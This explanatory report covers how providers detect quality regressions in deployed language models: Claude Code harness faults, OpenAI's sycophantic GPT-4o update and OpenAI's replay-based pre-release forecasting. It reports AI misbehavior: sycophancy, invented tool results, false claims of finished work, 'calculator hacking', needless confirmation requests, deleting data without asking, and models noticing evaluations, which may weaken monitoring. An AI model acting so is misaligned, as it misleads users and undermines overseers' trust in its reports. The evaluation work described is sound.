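When Kübler and colleagues ran the same test of a smaller Llama model twice, 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the chips or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Small rounding differences can change an answer. If the hypothetical misrouting adds 0.24 percentage points to the 1.3%, a team would need about 21,000 repeated questions to have the same 80% chance of detecting it.

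The direction of the flips matters more than their number. Two compressed versions of the smaller model each flipped about 9% of scores, but one lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the other lost none. A provider comparing its TPUs with its GPUs should therefore expect some answers to differ even when both work properly.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. On one benchmark, this cut the number of questions almost in half and kept most of the flips. But the reduced set would be risky as the only check for a fault like the compiler bug, because losing the most probable token can spoil an answer that the model normally gets right every time.

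### Splitting the scores by server

The signal is much stronger if the team knows which servers answered each request. Suppose the provider records the server group as an attribute on each model-call span and grades 20,000 live requests of similar length:

| Server group | Requests graded | Correct | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19,840 | 17,856 | 90.0% | 0.2 points |
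| Long-context | 160 | 96 | 60.0% | 3.9 points |
| All | 20,000 | 17,952 | 89.8% | 0.2 points |

The last row looks normal, but the gap between the first two is almost eight times its standard error. The team can get an equally clear result from far fewer grades by sampling the same number of requests from each server group. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about eight from the long-context servers. If the provider had five server groups and graded 200 requests from each, the faulty group would again differ from the others by about eight standard errors. To estimate the success rate for all users, the team would need to weight each group by its share of traffic.

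The graded requests should come from different conversations, because sticky routing keeps a conversation on the same server, and ten answers from one difficult conversation contain less information than ten from separate ones. The requests compared should also be of similar length, since long-context servers normally receive long documents, which may be harder to answer questions about. In this case, a simple rule could replace the grader. The trace already records the number of input tokens, so the provider could flag every short request that reached a long-context server.

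Engineers can read a table of scores by server without opening anyone's conversation, although the grader still has to process the text. They may also be tempted to try every attribute, and checking 30 groups raises the chance of a false alarm just as running 30 daily tests does. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.1 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, and the long-context group would still exceed it by a wide margin.

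A customer such as the web shop can't make this comparison, because its spans contain the public address of Anthropic's service, not the address of the machine behind it. It can compare the same model on Bedrock and on Anthropic's own service if it uses both. It can also check whether bad answers cluster in a few conversations, as they would under sticky routing.

OpenAI used this approach in October 2025, after users complained about its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), engineers changed the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had served it. They ran evaluations on each type of hardware and modeled how user retention varied with the server cluster, software version and other attributes. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in the evaluations, and the retention analysis gave some support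 to that finding, so OpenAI removed the hardware. It didn't publish how much worse the hardware performed. OpenAI found no single large cause for the complaints, but it did find a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

### What Anthropic promised and what followed

Anthropic promised continuous evaluations on production systems, evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy. It had also added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

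InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who criticized this plan for an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known correct result. He thought Anthropic was simply relying more on evaluations. A unit test could compare the token shortcut with an exact calculation, and one wrong result would reveal a fault without thousands of graded answers. Hearn has a good point, but such a test might still have missed this fault, which appeared only under certain conditions and depended on what other code ran nearby.

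Later incidents give only indirect evidence about the remedies. In November 2025, a small fraction of answers from Haiku 4.5 got worse, and Anthropic deployed a fix in about 20 hours, according to the copy of its notice in IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025). That is much faster than the month it took to start fixing the routing error, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the notice how it found the problem. In January 2026, mismatched server settings overloaded some of the machines running Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the disruption at about two hours over two incidents. Those requests failed with visible errors, though, so ordinary monitoring could catch them without judging answer quality.

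The complaints about Claude Code in early 2026, covered in the next section, provide the most informative evidence. Anthropic reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it could immediately rule out a fault in its model-serving systems, which it had been unable to do in August 2025. But its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported, because this time the faults were in the software around the model.

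## Claude Code in early 2026: a customer's logs and the provider's tests

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, in which a Claude model reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. The software around the model, called the harness, sets how much the model reasons, what instructions it gets and how much of the earlier session it sees. According to Anthropic, three changes to the harness made results worse in March and April 2026. The changes also affected two products built on the same software, but not customers who called the models directly.

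| Change | In force | Tests before release | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower scores, much shorter waits | Users' complaints |
| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code review, automated tests and staff use | Users' reports, then more than a week of investigation |
| Limit on response length | April 16 to 20 | No loss in several weeks of testing | A broader set of evaluations, which showed a 3% drop |

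The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its tests had already shown that medium performed slightly worse, but it accepted this in return for speed. It later called the decision the wrong tradeoff. A dialog told users about the change, and they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied any connection with a shortage of computing power.

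The April 7 end date doesn't apply to all users. Anthropic (2026) lists high effort as the new default for Team, Enterprise, API-key and cloud-platform users in its release notes for April 6 to 10. Pro and Max subscribers got it back only in the week of April 20, according to Anthropic's notes for that week. An analyst who compared Max users before and after April 7 would have seen no recovery and might have wrongly ruled out the effort setting.

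The deletion fault came from an attempt to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the model has the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic also caches recent requests, which makes the next one cheaper and faster, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to drop old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it dropped all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Users saw Claude Code repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

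Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

Token counts might have revealed the fault sooner. Each deletion changed the text of the next request, so it no longer matched the cached copy, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits so quickly. After an hour's pause, a normal session should have one request with few cached tokens, followed by requests with many, whereas the fault would have kept the cached count lower than expected. A monitoring rule can detect this pattern without using the text of the requests or a grader.

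Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tends to write a lot. A new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, a method called ablation. One evaluation in the broader set then showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

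Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks in that evaluation, whether 3% means percentage points, or how many other evaluations showed no drop. One bad result among twenty evaluations could easily be chance, though a drop of the same size in two models makes that less likely.

### Counting file reads

In early April, while two of these changes were still in force, Stella Laurenzo published an audit of Claude Code sessions on GitHub. Ben Vanik posted the analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), with a note that Claude had produced it from his data. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects between January 30 and April 1.

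| Period, with the audit's label | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 ("good") | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 ("transition") | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to 23 ("degraded") | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Claude Code logs every read and every edit as a separate tool call, so reads per edit is one count divided by another. No grader has to judge the code, so the result isn't affected by a grader missing errors, raising false alarms or changing when its provider updates it. Two analysts who apply the same counting rule to the same files will get the same answer. In an OpenTelemetry trace, the calculation takes one query over tool names, which the default settings include. The last column also requires file names, which are in the tool arguments that the default settings leave out.

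The web shop could track the share of refund answers that the assistant gave without looking up the order. If that share rose from 2% to 20% in a week, the team would know something had changed before anyone graded an answer.

However, a model that finds the right file at once needs fewer reads, so reading less doesn't necessarily mean working worse. Vanik's logs also show how often he interrupted the agent, which is a closer measure of quality. Interruptions rose from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls in the first period to 5.9 in the third, and to 11.4 in the last nine days. The increase supports his view that the work got worse, but a user who has lost trust in an agent may also stop it sooner.

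### Why did the agent read less?

The audit's weekly figures are more useful than its three periods for testing explanations:

| Week starting | Reads per edit | What changed that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 brings a new reasoning mode |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort; reasoning text starts to disappear from the logs |
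| March 9 | 2.2 | Reasoning text fully hidden |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Deletion fault begins |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Data end on April 1 |

The first figure covers three days at most, so it is weak evidence. Even without it, the ratio had roughly halved by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. About three-quarters of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 came before any of the three changes. The deletion fault overlaps with only the last week of data, and the length limit came two weeks after the data end. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms in the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes, which is true of the kinds of symptom but mostly not of their dates.

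The audit's summary links the decline to the removal of reasoning text from the logs, but this explanation has the same problem. The share of reasoning blocks with their text removed rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 100% on March 12, and most of the fall in reading had already happened by then.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that hiding the text changes only what users see, not how much the model reasons. He added that a model analyzing stored transcripts might mistake the missing text for a lack of reasoning. This is a good answer to the claim about hidden text, but it doesn't explain the fall in file reads, which is measured from tool calls. It also doesn't explain the audit's estimate that reasoning was already 67% shorter in late February, when all of it was still visible.

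For the later period, the audit estimates the length of hidden reasoning from the length of a signature stored with each block. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and readable reasoning text, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. Customers can't check whether this correlation held after the text was hidden.

Cherny attributed the shorter reasoning to the lower effort default and to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. Of these two changes, only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the February fall. But it arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9, so the logs can't separate its effect from that of the new model.

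Another user's sessions gave this suspicion some support. Cherny read five transcripts in which every request had used high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user reported that this brought a huge improvement, but another soon posted more bad sessions. The five transcripts were sent in because they had gone wrong, so they can't show how often the model skips reasoning and still gets the answer right. Anthropic's April 23 account doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

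The audit calls for Anthropic to include a count of reasoning tokens with every response, which would let customers look for such turns themselves even with the reasoning text hidden.

The audit also suggests, on weak evidence, that Anthropic rations reasoning when its servers are busy. After March 8, median reasoning was about 18% shorter in the evening and at night than in US working hours, the opposite of what users had suspected. The audit attributes this to heavy internet use in the evening, but that explanation seems to have come after the figures. The 1 a.m. value, the highest of the day, comes from only 13 blocks.

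Vanik's work also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. The audit's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the "good" period and 14,900 in the "degraded" one. New projects probably involve more new code, and an agent has less to read when it writes a file from scratch.

If an agent always made seven reads per edit in old code and one in new code, its overall ratio would be 6.6 when old code accounted for 93% of edits and 2.0 when it accounted for 17%. Such an extreme shift is unlikely, and the growth in March came too late to explain the fall in February, but that growth could account for some of the later decline. Comparing the same project before and after would remove much of the doubt, and the session files are already sorted by project.

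Most of February's requests to the model must be missing from the audit's data, which makes its reported 80-fold rise, from 1,498 requests in February to 119,341 in March, unreliable. The audit also counts 5,608 user prompts in February, and every prompt needs at least one request.

Vanik had also written a script that catches phrases the agent uses to stop early, dodge blame or ask permission to continue. The script was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But he added each phrase in response to an incident, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet. Running the finished list over the February transcripts would give a fair comparison. The total is also uncertain, because the five phrase categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. Errors like these are a good reason to recompute the figures in any analysis a model has written, especially one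 that supports what the person who asked for it already believes.

The fall in reads per edit is still far too large, and lasts too long, to be random noise, so the agent did behave differently in this user's sessions from mid-February. The logs aren't enough to identify the cause, because the model, its reasoning mode, the default effort and the workload all changed within about a month.

An experiment could have separated some of these causes at the time. Claude Code let users set effort to high and turn adaptive thinking off. Vanik could have taken 50 tasks from early February, restored the code to its state on those dates, and run each task under all four combinations of the two settings. That would have taken 200 runs, far fewer than his agents were doing in an ordinary week.

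### Recording every prompt line and default

An experiment like that is useful only if the team knows exactly what it ran. Experiment tracking, the practice of storing experiment runs so that a team can compare versions, usually covers the model and the application's code, but the length limit was one line of text and the effort change was one default value. Each of these changes creates a new version of the application and needs its own entry in the record.

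The software's version number isn't enough to establish what a customer was running. Claude Code went from 2.1.114 on April 18 to 2.1.335 by December 3, almost one number a day, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Release notes can also leave out the change that matters. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists more than thirty changes in the main release of April 16, but not the length limit. Two customers on the same version can also have different settings, as the Max and Enterprise subscribers did in mid-April.

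A trace should therefore record the values in force: the model, the effort level, the reasoning mode, the harness version and a hash of the system prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one character does. The April 16 release added an option to log full requests and responses as OpenTelemetry events, which a customer could have used to hash the system prompt each day. The same release added the length limit to the prompt, so there would have been no earlier hash to compare with, but the hash would have changed when Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. If the prompt includes the date or folder name, the customer has to remove them before hashing, or the hash will change whenever they do. Full requests also contain the customer's own code, so it makes sense to keep the hash and delete the rest.

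Changes to tools need the same treatment. In the week of April 20, the Mac and Linux versions of Claude Code replaced two search tools with search programs that the agent runs through the command line. On a chart of tool calls, searches would seem to disappear even if the agent searched as often as before. A customer who tracked reads and searches per edit would have had to change how they counted searches that week.

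### Testing one line at a time

Ablation can show which line of a prompt makes results worse, but it gets expensive. With a 40-line prompt and 1,000 tasks, a team has to run the whole dataset 41 times, once with the full prompt and once without each line. As with checks on many server groups, 40 comparisons also need a stricter threshold, here a z-score of about 3.2 instead of 1.96.

Removing prompt lines one at a time can also miss the effects of lines that work together. Anthropic found that the length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either one may make no difference, because the other still applies. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who found brevity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the limit. The user quotes phrases such as "short and concise", not the word limits, so Anthropic may well have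 removed the limits as it said. But these phrases are overlapping instructions, which a team should remove as a group as well as one by one.

As in the drift tests, pairing makes each comparison more sensitive. Suppose a team runs the same 1,000 coding tasks under both prompts, with these results:

| | Passes with the new prompt | Fails with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the old prompt | 735 | 65 |
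| Fails with the old prompt | 35 | 165 |

The pass rate falls from 80% to 77%. The paired calculation uses only the 100 tasks whose result changed:

z = (65 − 35) / √(65 + 35) = 30 / 10 = 3.0

If the team had kept only the two pass rates, it would have to treat them as separate samples:

z = (0.80 − 0.77) / √(0.785 × 0.215 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 1.6

When nothing has changed, chance produces a z-score of 3.0 or more in either direction about once in 370 comparisons, and one of 1.6 or more about once in nine. The 3-point fall therefore looks convincing when the calculation accounts for both prompts getting the same tasks, but doubtful under the formula for separate samples. That formula allows for one prompt getting harder tasks, which can't happen when both get the same ones. With separate samples, the team would need about 3,400 tasks per prompt to reach a z-score of 3.0.

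This only works if each task keeps the same identifier and content in every experiment run. If someone edits a task between runs, the team should leave it out of the comparison.

The paired test also doesn't show that the new prompt broke those 65 tasks, since some results change even between identical runs. To find out what went wrong, engineers should first rerun all 100 changed tasks several times under both prompts, then read the traces of the ones that consistently fail with the new prompt.

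### Releasing to a few users first

For changes that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic promised broader evaluations, soak periods and gradual rollouts. In a gradual rollout, a company gives the new version to a small random share of users and increases the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. A soak period is the minimum wait at each step. The company can compare users who have the new version with those who don't over the same weeks, so a new model or a busy month affects both groups equally. Vanik had no comparison group, which is the main reason no one can identify a cause from his logs.

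A rollout needs more data than the paired test, because each user normally does a given piece of work only once. A team needs about 2,900 graded sessions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%. If a service has 10,000 sessions a day and 5% of them get the new version, collecting enough sessions from that group takes six days, but the length limit was in force for only four.

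Random assignment should be by user rather than by session, so that nobody switches versions halfway through a project. The soak period has to be long enough for rare situations to arise. The deletion fault occurred only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a comparison made in the first hour would have found nothing. Even after several days, the team would see the fault much more clearly by comparing only resumed sessions.

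Companies often release software to their staff first, but this works only if staff use the same version as customers. Some of Anthropic's staff had been using a version for testing new features, and the company promised that more of them would use the exact public version.

By July, the Claude Code team had put some of these controls in place. In the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu conceded that the team was not completely confident that a given prompt change improves the output. The team first tests whether Claude completes coding tasks, then tests for habits that annoy users, such as finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue. It builds these tests from complaints, starting with the most important. Vanik's script had caught 40 such requests for permission in March, so a customer's list of phrases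 could have served as an early version of the test.

A designated owner now has to approve every change to the system prompt. Each model has its own prompt, and the one for the newest models is 80% shorter than before. A shorter prompt has fewer lines to test, but because the prompts are separate, a result for one model may not apply to another.

When a code change causes an incident, the team also adds the change to the evaluation dataset for its automated code reviewer. Anthropic reran the reviewer on the change that caused the deletion fault, with access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. One bug is weak evidence that the newer model is a better reviewer, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms either model raised on harmless changes.

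Customers have had a similar tool since September. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) describes a command that runs Claude Code on a set of test cases with and without a customer's plugin (an add-on for Claude Code) and compares the scores. A customer who repeats the run without the plugin every week on the same cases, and stores the settings with the results, can directly test whether Claude Code has changed.

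## OpenAI's replay of logged conversations before a release

Anthropic tested its length limit for Claude Code for several weeks without seeing any loss of quality. OpenAI had made a similar mistake a year earlier with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. An update had done well in offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared test cases, and in a trial with a small number of users, so OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

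None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet turned that research into a pre-release check. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good scores and released it. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behavior block future releases even when a user trial looks good.

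### Why users' ratings hid the fault

The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Sycophancy can raise these scores, which are supposed to reveal faults. Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job and sell candles. One version of the model points out that the candles would have to sell for $90 each, and the other calls the plan brave. Many users will prefer the second answer, at least at the time. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

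The update had also trained the model on this kind of rating, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which is a score that training pushes the model to increase. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do better in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

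A more direct test for sycophancy could give the model the same business plan twice, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the verdict changes. But someone would have to suspect the problem before they could write a test for it.

### Replaying a conversation with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which starts from ordinary conversations instead of a list of suspected faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

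1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and remove everything after it, including the reply.
2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
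5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

If a logged conversation has five user messages and the sampler picks the third, the candidate receives the first three messages and the old model's first two replies. It writes one reply and the simulation ends. The forecast could therefore miss a fault that builds up as the model responds to its own earlier replies, or as the user reacts to them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

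The third step matters most for a case like GPT-4o's. Even in 2026, the list had no category for sycophancy in general, though it covered some of the more serious effects with categories for encouraging harmful dependence on the assistant and reinforcing delusional beliefs. General flattery would have had to be found by the automated search, and OpenAI hasn't reported testing whether the search can find it.

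The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four releases were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The graders, also language models, looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were forbidden or unsafe content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to have finished work that wasn't done, and reasoning openly about being in a test.

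Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the second set.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 6.7. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but some individual forecasts were much worse:

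| Behavior, cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did very well in the first row, where it predicted that false statements about tools would triple. But in the last two rows, it predicted large falls in behaviors that became more common.

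Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, first appeared with GPT-5.1. A reviewer who saw a forecast of 1.7 would probably have concluded that GPT-5.4 had nearly stopped doing this, but the real rate was 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

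OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used "challenging prompts", real requests that OpenAI had collected because earlier models answered them badly. The prompts cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Across three successive releases, 13 of the rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts 7.

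Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so they couldn't predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the prompts on 7. The methods differed on only five of the 13 changes, and the simulation was right on all five. If the methods were equally good, one of them would be right on all five about one time in sixteen. The result favors the simulation, but the sample is small. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right on 20 and the prompts on 16.

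The other simple forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. This proved hard to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the actual number of cases would be if the forecast were correct:

loss = −[k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] / n

Here n is the number of replies, k is the number of cases found among them, and p is the forecast rate. A lower loss is better. For calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast gives a loss of about 0.0039, and the assumption of no change gives about 0.0033. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average loss was slightly higher, mostly because of calculator hacking. A test of whether the simulation was better overall gave a p-value of 0.66, so there is no evidence that it was.

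Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where the rates changed. It was closer than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates moved by at least a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. This result is of limited use because nobody knows before a release which rates will move, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviors chosen because their rates changed. The main disadvantage of assuming no change is that it can never provide a warning, whereas the simulation provided one about false statements on tools.

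The researchers also found two errors in their inputs. Someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the prediction that rates wouldn't change look worse than it was. The other error had weakened the challenging prompts. After both were corrected, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's exact rates better than the prompts did in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation, since they made the correction after seeing the data.

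### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. Apart from chance, any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real replies must come mostly from the environment. The gap between that replay and the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of using older conversations.

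The errors from the replay environment and from using older conversations can partly cancel. Suppose a behavior occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies after release. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 10, so the environment makes the rate too low by a factor of 3. Replaying the older conversations gives 15, which is 1.5 times the rate from the new ones. The forecast is then too low by only a factor of 2, and a team that checked only the forecast would underestimate the error from its environment.

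The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Web search is harder to reproduce because the pages and search results may have changed since the original conversation.

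The age of the conversations still matters. The rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. The researchers sampled from a long period and now think the most recent weeks might have been a better choice.

OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. It had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replay the same GPT-5.5 conversations and compared the two simulations. If the environment halves the measured rate for both models, the ratio between the rates will still be right, but it won't be if the environment affects one model more than the other, for instance because the new model searches the web more often.

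On that comparison, OpenAI predicted about 40% more forbidden sexual content (a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies), about 40% fewer unsafe replies on mental health, and roughly 30% fewer false claims of finished work. But it used a lenient significance threshold, at which one comparison in ten can pass by chance, and didn't correct for making many comparisons. With about 20 behaviors, up to two such findings could be due to chance. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the resulting rates differed from the model's real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehavior.

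OpenAI had also published experimental forecasts for GPT-5.5 but never completed the fifth step for them, because it had since changed the simulation too much to compare the forecasts fairly with the real rates. A team that wants to check its forecasts should keep the old sampling rules and grader available until it has graded the new traffic.

### Does the model recognize a replay as a test?

Models can often detect a test and may behave better as a result. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any discussion of how someone would grade or oversee it.

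| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

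The model mostly relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. In some of the real conversations it classified as tests, users were trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for homework help. Replays avoid most of these signs because a real person wrote the user's side of the conversation.

The results for coding agents are less reassuring. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol replay 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays. The rate was 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so the difference may be partly due to the models rather than the simulation.

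A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. It counted actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Since both models had the same tasks, the paired test from the previous section applies. It gives a z-score of at least 3.8, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was slightly larger among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, which suggests that noticing the test doesn't fully explain Astra's better behavior. But the monitor judged misbehavior from the chain of thought, which, as noted earlier, reveals less for Astra than for Sol, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehavior that the monitor missed.

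### Replaying an agent without touching live systems

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return. If the shop tests a new model on last month's refund conversations, the model may look up an order that has since changed, or issue a real refund to a customer who asked about one weeks ago. OpenAI faces the same problem on a larger scale, because a single Codex task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services.

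Williams and colleagues used another language model to write the results that the tools would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's employees for which they had a complete copy of the code. The simulator had four kinds of help:

- It could see the original run. If the new model made the same call as the old one, it could return the recorded result, including any network failure.
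- It had a copy of the code from the time of the task, in an isolated environment where it could run commands.
- It could search a database of earlier tool calls and their results.
- It had access to online services, but could only read from them.

OpenAI measured realism by showing another model a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and asking it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the later tests, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. Those tests used a newer model as the judge, so the lower figures may reflect a better judge rather than worse simulations. A score of 50% would show only that one particular judge can't tell the difference.

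Comparing the simulation's rates of misbehavior with those in real use is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the real traffic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehavior than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees started using the model. OpenAI doesn't give the figures behind that comparison.

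The shop could do much of this with ordinary code. When the new model asks for the same order, a replay can return the delivery date stored in the trace, provided the shop had turned on recording for tool results. The shop should also store the policy passages that the search returned, or the replay will answer old questions using the current policy. If the new model asks for an order that isn't in the trace, the shop can create a test record or exclude that conversation. It should report how many conversations it excluded, because the new model behaves differently in them and excluding them could hide the change the shop is looking for.

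### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could use a public collection instead. The collection, WildChat, contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

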